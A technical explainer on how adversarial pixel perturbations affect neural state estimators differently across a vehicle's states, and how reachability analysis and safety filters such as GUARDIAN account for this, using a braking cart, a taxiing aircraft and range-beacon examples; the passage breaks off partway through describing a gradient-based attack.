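# How an adversary's effect on camera-based state estimates varies with the state, and how reachable sets account for it

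## The camera, the attacker and the safe set

Camera-based state estimation means estimating a vehicle's state from the images of an onboard camera. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the vehicle at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. In many recent designs, a neural network makes the estimate and a controller uses it to steer. A *neural state estimator* is a network that maps an image, or another measurement, to an estimate of the state.

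An attacker is known to be able to change such a network's output a great deal by changing the pixels very slightly, in a pattern computed for the purpose. The same size of change may shift the estimate by centimetres when the vehicle is in one place and by metres when it is in another. Whether the error does any harm also depends on location, since a metre matters more at the edge of a runway than in the middle. A safety guarantee has to account for both effects. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines computed bounds on the network's output with reachability analysis, the part of control theory that works out which states a system can get to.

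### The closed loop

Time runs in short steps, and the same five things happen in each.

1. The vehicle is in a true state $x_t$, which nothing on board measures directly.
2. The camera produces an image $y_t = h(x_t, d^y_t)$. The image depends on the state and on everything else that alters the picture, which the model collects in the noise term $d^y_t$.
3. The neural state estimator turns the image into an estimate, $\hat{x}_t = L_\theta(y_t)$.
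4. The controller turns the estimate into a command, $u_t = K(\hat{x}_t)$.
5. The vehicle moves to its next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$. The disturbance $d_t$ stands for outside forces, worn actuators and whatever the model of the vehicle gets wrong.

The problem arises between steps 4 and 5, because the command depends on the estimate but the motion depends on the true state. If the estimate puts an aircraft two metres to the left of where it is, the aircraft gets a steering command suited to the wrong position, and the next image is taken from wherever that command leads. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, but an attacker can make them all push the same way. The error on a single image is therefore a poor guide to safety. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that a perception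 error may be harmless for a stationary robot but catastrophic for a fast drone.

### The attacker and the two errors

The attacker acts between steps 2 and 3. The estimator receives $\tilde{y}_t = y_t + \Delta y_t$ instead of $y_t$, and the only restriction on the added pattern is

$$\|\Delta y_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so no pixel may change by more than ε, the *perturbation budget*. The attacker may change all the pixels at once, brightening some and darkening others, and may choose a new pattern at every step. If black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

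In the experiments of Rober and colleagues, the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, picks a false state, and looks for the pattern that brings the estimate closest to it. The attacker searches with projected gradient descent, which improves the pattern step by step while staying within the budget. The guarantee they aim for has to hold for every pattern the budget allows, however the attacker found it. But it still depends on the budget covering the changes that actually occur, and a skid mark or a hard shadow can exceed the budget by changing a few pixels by far more than 0.02.

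Even without an attacker the estimate is never exact. The *nominal error* is the estimator's error on an unattacked measurement, and Rober and colleagues assume a fixed bound on it for each component of the state: $|\hat{x}_{t,i} - x_{t,i}| \le e_i$. They suggest establishing the bound in a calibration stage after training. The error under attack then splits into two parts:

$$|L_\theta(\tilde{y}) - x| \;\le\; |L_\theta(\tilde{y}) - L_\theta(y)| \;+\; |L_\theta(y) - x| .$$

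The first term on the right is the distance the attack moves the estimate, and the second is the nominal error. The largest value of the first term over all perturbations within the budget is the estimator's *sensitivity* at that state. If the nominal error is at most 0.5 m and the attack can move the estimate by 2 m, the estimate may be up to 2.5 m from the truth.

It is useful to treat the nominal error and the attacker's effect separately because the evidence for them is different. Untampered test images can support a bound on the nominal error, but no number of them can show how much error an attacker could add. The bound on the nominal error is also the less reliable of the two assumptions. It holds for conditions like those of the calibration, and fog that was absent from the calibration images may break it even without an attacker. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty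 via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a single error term that covers every cause. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves open how large the term must be when there is an attacker.

### Safe now and safe later

A designer first specifies which states are acceptable, using a function $c(x)$ that is positive when the vehicle is clear of failure and negative when it has failed. This function is usually the distance to the nearest failure. The *safe set* consists of all states with $c(x) \ge 0$, and the rest form the failure set.

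A state can be in the safe set even when a collision is about to happen. A car heading for a wall at motorway speed is still in the set when it is one metre away, though it can no longer stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this problem as fundamental to safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which no later action avoids disaster. The analysis therefore has to cover future states as well as the current one.

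A *reachable set* is the set of states a system can get to under all allowed disturbances and errors. One can compute it forwards from the vehicle's current state or backwards from failure. Computing backwards gives the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the system can be driven into failure within a given time. Lin and colleagues include a state in the tube if, whatever the control does, some disturbance causes failure within that time. Chakraborty and colleagues compute the tube for one fixed vision-based controller, so it contains the states from which that controller ends in failure. Under the same disturbances, a fixed controller's tube is at least as large as the tube for the best possible control, because no controller can do better than that control.

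The *value function* $V(x)$ does the bookkeeping. It gives the worst-case margin to failure under the best control, or, in the description of *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), it records the trajectory's closest approach to the failure set. In discrete time one computes it backwards from a final step $T$:

$$V_T(x) = c(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \min\Big( c(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{d}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big).$$

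The formula describes a game between control and disturbance. With no time left, the value is the present margin. One step earlier, control chooses a command $u$, and the disturbance then chooses the $d$ that takes the vehicle to the state with the lowest value. The previous round of the computation has already supplied the values of these states. Control therefore chooses the $u$ that makes this lowest value as high as possible. The outer minimum keeps the value from exceeding the present margin, so a trajectory that passes through a wall and comes out on the far side still counts as a crash.

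Each further step back either lowers the value or leaves it unchanged. Repeating the step until the values stop changing gives $V(x)$. (Rober and colleagues write this as a limit with $k \to \infty$, although $k$ counts down from $T$. *CN-CBF* (2026) correctly takes time to minus infinity in the continuous-time version.) The method is usually called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability because its continuous-time version is a partial differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi.

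The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which some control keeps the system safe whatever the disturbance does. It is the complement of the backward reachable tube over an unlimited time, except possibly at the boundary, which some authors count as safe and others as failed. The set is called maximal because it contains every other set of acceptable states in which a controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely, which is why *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes the value function as the least conservative certificate available.

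A *safety filter* uses the value function to check the controller's commands while the vehicle is moving. In the form that Rober and colleagues take as their baseline, a command passes if $\min_d V(f(x,u,d)) \ge 0$, which means the vehicle will still be in the maximal safe set one step later, even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, the filter replaces the command with the one that maximizes this minimum.

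### A braking cart

Take a cart that rolls towards a wall. Its state is its distance $s$ from the wall and its speed $v$, and the margin $c$ is just $s$. The brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs $v^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop, so at that speed every state less than 10 m from the wall is already lost, although the cart has touched nothing. The best control is full braking, and the closest approach under full braking is

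$$V(s,v) = s - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

Let the controller propose to coast, at 10 m/s, with a new decision every tenth of a second.

| Distance | Value now | Value after 0.1 s of coasting | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2 m | 1 m | lets the cart coast |
| 11 m | 1 m | 0 m | lets the cart coast |
| 10.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 m | brakes fully; the value stays at 0.5 m |
| 9 m | −1 m | −2 m | brakes fully; the cart hits the wall at about 3 m/s |

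Each decision to coast lowers the value by a metre, while full braking leaves it unchanged, so the filter can leave the controller alone until the last moment when braking still works. That moment comes earlier if a disturbance may reduce braking to 4 m/s², because the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m. Distances between 10 and 12.5 m then drop out of the maximal safe set.

All of this assumes that the filter has access to the true state $s$, because the control command in the recursion depends on it. Lin and colleagues stress that dropping this assumption changes the structure of the game, so adding another disturbance is not enough.

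Suppose the position estimate is 12 m, with an error of up to 3 m either way, so the cart may be anywhere between 9 and 15 m from the wall. A filter that treats the estimate as exact computes a value of 2 m and allows coasting, which leads to a crash if the cart is really at 9 m. A filter that accounts for the error must test the position in the interval nearest the wall, so it starts braking once the estimate falls below 14 m instead of 11 m. The extra 3 m is a *safety margin*, the distance from the edge of the safe set at which the system must act because its state is uncertain.

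The margin can make the cart brake too early. When the estimate is 14 m, the cart may really be 17 m away, and it then brakes 6 m sooner than it has to. If the 3 m error can occur only along one stretch of track and the error elsewhere stays below half a metre, a 3 m margin everywhere wastes most of the track, but a half-metre margin everywhere leads to a collision on the bad stretch. Uncertain speed calls for a still larger margin, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A cart that may be travelling at 11 m/s needs 12.1 m to stop.

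The cart is an easy case in one respect, because braking is the right action at every position in the interval and uncertainty affects only when to brake. A vehicle with an edge on either side has to steer, and if the interval is wide enough to reach both edges, the positions at its two ends require opposite steering commands.

### The taxiing aircraft

Much of the work on this problem uses a small aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. The task comes from TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system works. A network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a simple controller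 steers using these two estimates.

The version in later studies has a different and much smaller network. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built it for a Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They crop the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each 200 by 360 colour frame, resize the rest to 128 by 256 and convert it to greyscale. They then divide the image into boxes of 16 by 16 pixels, replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, and shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5. The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The network has one convolutional layer and two small dense layers, with 32 rectified linear units in all. Julian and colleagues kept it this small partly so that neural network verification, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's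 output over a set of inputs, would run quickly.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) turned the taxiing task into a benchmark that others adopted. They trained a second network to generate the runway images so they could analyse the camera, estimator and controller as one mathematical object. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses the task to check how faithful its generated images are.

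The state consists of the position along the runway, the lateral offset $p$ from the centreline, and the heading error $\theta$. (Rober and colleagues write the offset as $p_y$, and Lin and colleagues as $p_x$.) The network estimates only $p$ and $\theta$. The aircraft moves at a constant 5 m/s and fails when it is more than 10 m to either side of the centreline, so $c(x) = 10 - |p|$. This limit is lenient compared with Boeing's requirement for the original TaxiNet, which was to stay within 1.5 m.

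In the discrete model of Rober and colleagues each step lasts 0.1 s and

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,(5 \sin\theta_t + d^p_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,(\tan\phi_t + d^\theta_t),$$

where the steering angle $\phi$ stays within 12° either way and the disturbances are small. The ordinary controller sets $\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$. At the very edge of the runway, with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, it asks for only 7.4°, which leaves a safety filter some steering in reserve.

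The aircraft needs room to turn, just as the cart needs room to stop. At full steering it turns on a circle of about 23.5 m radius. If it points 30° towards the edge, it moves another 3.15 m sideways before it runs parallel to the runway, even with no disturbance. At that heading, an aircraft offset by more than about 6.85 m towards that edge cannot avoid crossing it.

The perturbation budget applies to the 128 numbers that enter the network, not to the camera frame. An attacker with access to the onboard computer can alter each number individually. An attacker who changes the scene instead must create a pattern that survives the averaging, and brightening everything uniformly has no effect because the last processing step removes it. Results for 128 inputs may not carry over to a network that takes the full frame of 216,000 colour values.

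The aircraft's position along the runway affects the camera image, because the centreline is dashed and the view changes as the aircraft passes from a dash to a gap. Neither the failure condition nor the steering rule includes this position.

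## Why the same perturbation causes different errors in different states

Two causes make a perturbation of fixed size more harmful in some states than in others. The first is the scene. In some places the vehicle can move a long way while the image hardly changes, so no estimator can estimate its state accurately there. The second is the network, which also responds to pixel patterns that no movement of the vehicle would produce, and does so more strongly in some places than in others. A designer has to know which cause is responsible, because better training can reduce only the second. Reducing the first requires a different camera, an extra sensor or better markings on the ground.

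### States that look alike

Suppose the images of two states $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. Average them pixel by pixel. The average lies within ε of both, so an attacker with budget ε can produce it from either state. The estimator then receives the same picture in both cases and has to return the same estimate $\hat{x}$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|x - \hat{x}| + |\hat{x} - x'| \;\ge\; |x - x'|,$$

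so in one of the two cases the error is at least half the distance between the states. How the estimator works is irrelevant here. The bound holds for a neural network, for a geometric calculation and for a pilot looking at the same picture.

Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*. The feasible set of a measurement contains every state that could have produced it under some allowed noise. The smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve lies between half the diameter of the largest feasible set and the whole diameter. An estimator achieves it by returning the point whose distance to the farthest state in the feasible set is smallest. On a line this point is the midpoint, and the error is exactly half the diameter. In a plane the error can be larger. If three states at the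 corners of a triangle with sides of 1 m can all produce the same image, the best estimate is the centre of the triangle, which is 0.58 m from each corner. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) gives the same bounds for state estimation, then looks for estimators that are suboptimal but still good.

The theorem gives one number for the whole problem because it takes the worst case over all measurements. The variation between states appears in the individual feasible sets, some of which are a few centimetres across and others many metres.

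A feasible set can be large even with no attacker. On the taxiing aircraft's runway, two positions exactly one dash-and-gap apart give almost the same view of the centreline, so a single image is not enough to distinguish them unless something else in it differs. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated landing with black-and-white images of 200 by 200 pixels, where several poses (positions and orientations) can produce identical images. At long range many images look very similar, and the paper's guaranteed pose estimates are tighter close to the target.

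### An accurate estimator has to be steep

The same limit has a local form, which is easier to calculate. Let $Dh$ be the matrix of derivatives of the measurements with respect to the state, so that each column holds the change in every pixel per unit of one state quantity. Let $DL$ be the matrix of derivatives of the estimate with respect to the pixels. If the estimator is exact, then $L(h(x)) = x$ for all states near the current one, and the chain rule gives

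$$DL \cdot Dh = I .$$

In the direction of motion that changes the image least, one metre of movement changes the image by $\sigma_{\min}(Dh)$, the smallest singular value of $Dh$. An accurate estimator has to turn this change back into one metre, so the norm of $DL$ is at least $1/\sigma_{\min}(Dh)$. This lower bound varies with the state because $Dh$ does.

These norms are Euclidean, but the attacker's budget ε applies to each pixel separately. The measure that fits this budget is $g$, the change in the most affected pixel per metre of motion, in the direction that makes it smallest. The attacker can add the image change that motion in this direction would cause, scaled so that the most affected pixel changes by ε. This moves the estimate by $\varepsilon/g$. With ε = 0.02, the estimate moves 0.1 m where $g$ is 0.2 per metre and 5 m where $g$ is 0.004 per metre. The ambiguity bound gives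 the same figure to first order, since two states $2\varepsilon/g$ apart in this direction have images that differ by 2ε in the most affected pixel.

Rober and colleagues use a one-dimensional system that shows this without any network. The state $x$ runs from −1 to 1, and the measurement is

$$y = \tfrac14 \log\!\Big(\frac{4}{x+3} - 1\Big).$$

The estimator is the exact inverse of the measurement function, a stretched sigmoid curve. (The printed formula for it is missing a minus sign in front of $y$.) The magnitude of its slope is 0.2 at $x = 0.95$ and 4 at $x = -0.95$, so a measurement error of 0.1 moves the estimate by about 0.02 near the upper limit and about 0.4 near the lower one. Since the estimator is exact, this factor of 20 arises because the measurement changes much less with the state near the lower limit than near the upper one.

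Real estimators are not exact. A bound on the nominal error doesn't limit the slope at a single point, because a small error can still change quickly, but it does limit the average slope over longer distances. Suppose the nominal error is at most 0.5 m, and two states 5 m apart have images that differ by at most 0.02 in any pixel. The two estimates must then be at least 4 m apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 per pixel can turn the first image into the second and move the estimate by at least 4 m.

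*The troublesome kernel* (2020), a study of image reconstruction, proves that if a continuous map accurately reconstructs two different images from nearly equal linear measurements, its output must change sharply somewhere near those measurements. The paper's example is a medical scan with and without a small tumour. The scanner records mainly low spatial frequencies, in which the tumour hardly shows. If a network is trained to reconstruct both scans correctly, a very small change to the data can make it add or remove the tumour. More training examples of the same kind do not fix this, because the sensitivity comes from reconstructing both scans correctly.

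The comparison with scanners is imperfect. A typical scan in that study has 65,536 unknown pixel values and only 16,384 measurements, so most changes to the picture do not affect the data. A vehicle's state has a handful of unknowns and its camera image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so every movement usually changes the image at least slightly, and what matters is how much.

An inaccurate estimator can have low sensitivity. One that always returns the centreline has a sensitivity of zero, so no attacker can change its estimate, but its nominal error is as large as the aircraft's offset. A low sensitivity therefore means little without the nominal error for the same states.

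### What the network adds

In the taxiing task, the state has three components, so movement can change the 128 input numbers in only three independent directions at each state. Accuracy on clean images therefore fixes three combinations of each output's 128 derivatives with respect to the inputs. Varied lighting in the training images may fix a few more. The rest depend on the initial weights and how training proceeds.

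Many matrices $DL$ satisfy $DL \cdot Dh = I$. The one with the smallest Euclidean norm is the pseudo-inverse $Dh^\dagger$, which least-squares estimation also uses. Any other solution has the form $Dh^\dagger + N$ with $N \cdot Dh = 0$. To first order, $N$ does not affect the estimate when the image changes because of real movement, so a test on clean images cannot detect it. An attacker can still exploit its full effect by changing the image in ways that real movement cannot.

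How far an attack can move the estimate follows from a short calculation. Under a per-pixel budget, the attacker raises each pixel by ε if its derivative is positive and lowers it by ε if the derivative is negative. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the first-order error in component $i$ of the estimate is

$$\varepsilon \sum_j \left| \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_j} \right| .$$

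*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this bound from Hölder's inequality and notes that each input has a small effect but the total can be decisive. Suppose each of 128 inputs has a derivative of 0.5 m per unit of brightness, and ε is 0.02. One input can then move the estimate by at most 0.01 m, but all 128 together can move it by 1.28 m. If every input instead changes by 0.02 with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel and the typical error is about 0.11 m. Testing with random noise added to the images would therefore give less than a tenth of the true sensitivity.

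*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) applies the same reasoning to image classifiers and reports that the first-order predictions closely matched its experiments. It also found that penalizing large gradients during training gave some protection even against multi-step attacks. The penalty may also help state estimators, but their output differs from that of classifiers, and the penalty cannot reduce an accurate estimator's sensitivity below the limit imposed by the scene.

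The formula is exact only while the derivatives stay constant. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. The input space therefore divides into many pieces, each with its own linear formula, and the derivatives jump at the borders between them. The small TaxiNet network has 32 units and so could have $2^{32}$ on-off patterns, although real inputs produce only a fraction of these. Two neighbouring positions on the runway can fall into different pieces and have quite different sensitivities for no geometric reason.

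A perturbation can also cross such a border. For example, the function $10\max(0,\, y - 0.51)$ of a single input $y$ has zero derivative at $y = 0.5$, so the first-order estimate of its sensitivity there is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can raise $y$ to 0.52, which switches the unit on and raises the output by 0.1. First-order estimates are useful for explaining where errors come from, but they can't be used as guarantees.

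### Distance, height and contrast

The scene's share of the sensitivity follows from the geometry of the camera. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. As *Disparity Sliding Window* (2018) notes, the slope of this relation shrinks with the square of the distance. Turned round, an error of one pixel in the measured width becomes a distance error of

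$$\frac{Z^2}{fW} .$$

With the camera used by Ladner and colleagues ($f = 250$), a runway 40 m wide spans 100 pixels at a distance of 100 m, and a one-pixel error in its measured width changes the distance estimate by about 1 m. At 300 m the runway spans about 33 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by about 9 m. At 50 m the change is only about 0.25 m, but the runway fills all 200 columns of the image, and its edges leave the picture if the camera moves any closer.

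Stereo cameras obey the same formula with the distance between the two lenses in place of $W$, as *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives. A runway known to be 40 m wide therefore acts like a stereo camera whose lenses are 40 m apart. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) notes that the stereo error grows towards the edge of the field of view, where the two lenses are effectively closer together. Consistent with the formula, *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey of roadside and onboard systems, recommends reducing the error with long focal lengths, high resolution and measurements taken as close to the vehicle as possible.

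Errors in sideways offset and camera angle scale differently with distance. Shifting the camera sideways by $p$ moves a point at distance $Z$ by $fp/Z$ pixels, so the offset error from a one-pixel perturbation grows linearly with distance, from 0.4 m at 100 m to 1.2 m at 300 m. A small turn moves every distant point by the same number of pixels, so a one-pixel perturbation causes an angle error of about 0.23° at any range.

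These figures assume that only one quantity is unknown. If both the offset and the heading are unknown, a small turn can offset the effect of a sideways shift on the image, and the two can be told apart only by comparing near and far points. If a marker at 100 m and another at 300 m are each misplaced by one pixel, in opposite directions, the offset error is 1.2 m, compared with 0.4 m from the near marker alone when the heading is known. In the Jacobian argument, the direction of motion that changes the image least is often a combination of shift and turn. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a study of runway cameras, accordingly distinguishes the case where another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, leaving three unknowns, from the case where the camera has to recover all six.

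An aircraft on approach gets lower as it gets closer, so the distance error caused by a given pixel error does not always shrink. A ground point at distance $Z$ appears $fH/Z$ pixels below the horizon when the camera is at height $H$, so one pixel of vertical error shifts the distance estimate by $Z^2/(fH)$. This shift is 12 m when the aircraft is 300 m away and 30 m up, and just over 13 m when it is 100 m away and 3 m up. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that at low altitude, recovering the pose from runway points becomes sensitive to small errors in where the points appear.

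The attacker changes brightness, and the steepness of an edge determines how far that change moves the edge's apparent position. Where brightness rises by $s$ per pixel across an edge, adding $\varepsilon$ to every pixel near it moves the apparent edge by about $\varepsilon/s$ pixels. On a clear day, brightness might rise by 0.5 over two pixels, so $s$ is 0.25 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 moves the edge by 0.08 pixels. In haze, brightness might rise by only 0.05 over the same two pixels, and the same $\varepsilon$ moves the edge by 0.8 pixels. If the attacker moves both runway edges outwards, the error in the runway's width is twice the shift of one edge.

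| | Clear edges (0.5 rise) | Faint edges (0.05 rise) |
|---|---|---|
| Runway at 100 m | 0.16 m | 1.6 m |
| Runway at 300 m | 1.4 m | 14 m |

The entries are the errors in distance under the same perturbation budget, and the largest is 90 times the smallest. They apply to an estimator that only locates the two edges, so they exclude any error a network would add.

Fitting each edge to many rows of pixels averages out random noise, but it doesn't help against an attacker, who shifts the edge the same way in every row. If the contrast falls to 0.04, twice the budget, the attacker can erase the edge by darkening the bright side and brightening the dark side. If the edges were the only clue to distance, the images of a near and a far runway would then differ by at most 2ε, and the ambiguity bound would cover the full range of possible distances.

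### Range beacons under attack

Rober and colleagues demonstrate state-dependent sensitivity most directly in an experiment that uses range measurements instead of images. A vehicle moves in a plane and measures its distance to four beacons at known positions. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two speeds, and it can accelerate by up to 5 m/s² along each axis. The disturbances are negligible, at 0.00001, so the attack and the network itself are practically the only sources of error.

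The state estimator is a network with two 256-neuron hidden layers. Its input is the last three sets of ranges, twelve numbers in all, because a single set contains no information about speed. The controller steers the vehicle along a roughly circular path inside a 10 by 10 m square, and leaving the square counts as failure. The attacker may change each range by up to 0.05 and uses projected gradient descent to pull the estimated position towards the centre of the circle. The controller then corrects for a vehicle that appears too far in by steering it outwards, towards the edge of the square.

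Rober and colleagues ran this experiment with the beacons in a square and in a triangular layout that puts most of them along one diagonal. They tested each layout with two safety filters, a standard one that treats the estimate as exact and GUARDIAN, which allows for every state consistent with the attacked measurement. Each combination has twenty sample trajectories.

The triangular layout produced larger estimation errors, especially near the top left and bottom right of the path. With the standard filter, some trajectories left the square, but Rober and colleagues do not report how many. With GUARDIAN, all trajectories stayed inside for both layouts. In the triangular layout, they also bent further away from the edge where the attack was most effective. Each step took about 4 ms to compute.

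The explanation that Rober and colleagues offer is geometric. Beacons along one diagonal give redundant information about movement along it and little about movement across it. To quantify this they use a version of the Fisher information matrix, which in statistics describes how much a set of noisy measurements reveals about the unknowns:

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} J^\top J, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} .$$

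$J$ is the matrix called $Dh$ earlier in this section. For range measurements, each of its rows is the unit vector along the line between a beacon and the vehicle. The condition number $\kappa$, calculated from this matrix, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the second largest. The other two eigenvalues are zero because the ranges at one instant do not depend on speed. A high condition number means that the measurements give much more information about one direction than about the other.

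Rober and colleagues map this condition number for each layout, alongside the volume of the verified set, which is the range of states that neural network verification cannot rule out at each position. For the triangular layout, both maps appear to have high values in similar places. This comparison is by eye, as they report no correlation or other statistic.

The resemblance suggests that geometry explains much of the variation in this estimator, but it is limited evidence. The volume multiplies errors in position by errors in speed, while the condition number concerns position only. A large verified set can also come from irregularities in the network or from loose bounds, and the maps cannot separate these effects from those of geometry. A camera network, with thousands of inputs and no simple formula for $h$, might not show the same agreement.

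### The condition number as a measure

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ multiplies both eigenvalues, so it cancels in their ratio. A layout therefore has the same condition number whether the attacker can change the ranges by a millimetre or by ten metres. The condition number describes the shape of the error region but not its size, which a safety margin depends on.

In simple layouts the two go together. Take two beacons whose directions, seen from the vehicle, are an angle $\alpha$ apart. The attacker does best by lengthening one range and shortening the other, which moves the estimate sideways, across the line of sight that runs midway between the beacons. The resulting error is

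$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sin(\alpha/2)} .$$

For ε = 0.05 m, the worst-case position error is about 0.07 m when the beacons are at right angles and about 0.29 m when they are 20° apart. The condition number also rises, from 1 to 32, so it correctly indicates which layout is worse.

With more beacons, the agreement no longer holds. If three beacons lie in the same direction and a fourth lies at right angles to them, the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are 3 and 1, so the condition number is 3. If the four beacons instead surround the vehicle, one in each quarter, both eigenvalues are 2 and the condition number is 1. Yet the worst error the attacker can cause is the same in both layouts.

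If each range had an independent random error, averaging the ranges from three aligned beacons would cut the variance in their direction to a third. Fisher information assumes errors of this kind. But an attacker who can change each measurement by up to a fixed amount can shift all three ranges equally, and their average is then off by as much as a single range would be.

The quantity that does measure the worst case, for a least-squares estimator, comes from the pseudo-inverse. Such an estimator turns a measurement change $\Delta y$ into an error $J^\dagger \Delta y$, so the largest first-order error in coordinate $i$ is

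$$\varepsilon \sum_j \big| J^\dagger_{ij} \big| ,$$

the budget times the sum of the absolute values in row $i$. Turning the coordinate axes until this sum is as large as possible gives the largest error in any direction. Unlike the condition number, the result is in metres and grows with the budget.

| Beacon directions, seen from the vehicle | Eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ | Condition number | Largest error for ε = 0.05 m |
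|---|---|---|---|
| two, 90° apart | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.071 m |
| two, 20° apart | 1.94 and 0.06 | 32 | 0.288 m |
| three together, one at 90° | 3 and 1 | 3 | 0.071 m |
| three together, one at 20° | 3.91 and 0.09 | 44 | 0.288 m |
| four, 90° apart all round | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.071 m |
| four, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.065 m |

The fourth row helps explain why the maps in the beacon experiment look alike. Where all the beacons lie in nearly the same direction, the condition number and the error both rise steeply, and a heat map shows mainly these extremes. The condition number and the error don't match at moderate values, where a designer would most need the condition number to compare two reasonable layouts.

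Adding beacons reduces the uncertainty in position only up to a point. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) considers the ideal case of measuring the distance to every point in the space. If each measurement may be wrong by at most 0.05 m, the positions consistent with all of them lie within 0.1 m of each other. With a limited number of measurements, these positions can be spread over a much wider region.

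Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use the same pseudo-inverse for a camera. They linearize the image positions of the runway corners around the current pose to find how an error in each corner shifts each component of the pose. They consider errors that can be of any size but affect only a few corners, such as when a network mistakes one corner for another. Four corners give eight numbers for six unknowns, which leaves enough redundancy to check for one faulty corner at a time. Without a limit on either the number of faulty corners or the size of the errors, the pose error has no finite bound, because an error that imitates a real movement fits the geometry perfectly and passes every consistency check. A perturbation budget limits the size, so the row sums give a finite bound even if every measurement is wrong. The consistency check still can't detect an attack that imitates a movement. *From Decoupled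 to Coupled* (2026) uses a similar linear approximation in the opposite direction, to convert an acceptable pose error into an acceptable error for each point in the image.

Even the row sums describe only a least-squares estimator. In the last layout of the table, the best possible estimator would have a worst-case error of 0.054 m, against 0.065 m for least squares, and a trained network may do worse than both. A network's sensitivity depends on its own derivatives, which can change within the perturbation budget. With a camera, $h$ also includes the whole scene, so nobody can write down $Dh$ as one can for four beacons. The sensitivity of an image-based estimator therefore has to be computed from the network itself, at each state and over every perturbation within the budget.

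## Measuring sensitivity across the state space

The exact sensitivity at a state usually takes too much computation to find, but an engineer can bound it from below and above. An attack finds one harmful pattern within the budget, and the error it causes is a lower bound. Neural network verification gives an upper bound on the error that any pattern within the budget can cause. Doing both over a grid of states produces two maps, and the true sensitivity at each grid state lies between their values.

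### From a grid of states to two maps

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of states that covers the region where the vehicle will operate, including every quantity that affects the image. For the taxiing aircraft, this means the position along the runway as well as the offset and the heading.
2. Collect several images at each state, in different light and weather.
3. For each image and each component of the estimate, record the highest and lowest values an attack can reach, and the highest and lowest values verification allows.
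4. Keep the worst values over all the images at a state, and map them.

A grid with offsets from −10 to 10 m in steps of 0.5 m, headings from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°, and ten positions between one dash of the centreline and the next has 12,710 states. Twenty images per state gives 254,200 images. Rober and colleagues report that a complete control step, including verification, takes 0.032 s on the small runway images, so the upper map would take a little over two hours on their computer. Collecting the images outside a simulator is much harder than analysing them.

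A network with a single input pixel $z$ shows what the maps record. Let

$$\hat{x} = z + 4\max(0,\, z - 0.5)$$

and let ε be 0.05. The estimate rises with slope 1 up to $z = 0.5$ and with slope 5 above it.

| Pixel $z$ | Estimate | Lowest under attack | Highest under attack | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

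At $z = 0.5$ the attacker can raise the estimate by 0.25 but lower it by only 0.05. The sensitivity there is 0.25, which half the width of the range would understate, so the maps must include both ends of the range.

### Searching for the worst pattern

Projected gradient descent starts from the unattacked image $y$ and a false state $x^*$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, gives the derivative of the distance between the estimate and the false state with respect to every pixel. The attack moves each pixel by a small step η in the direction that reduces this distance, then clips the total change to the budget:

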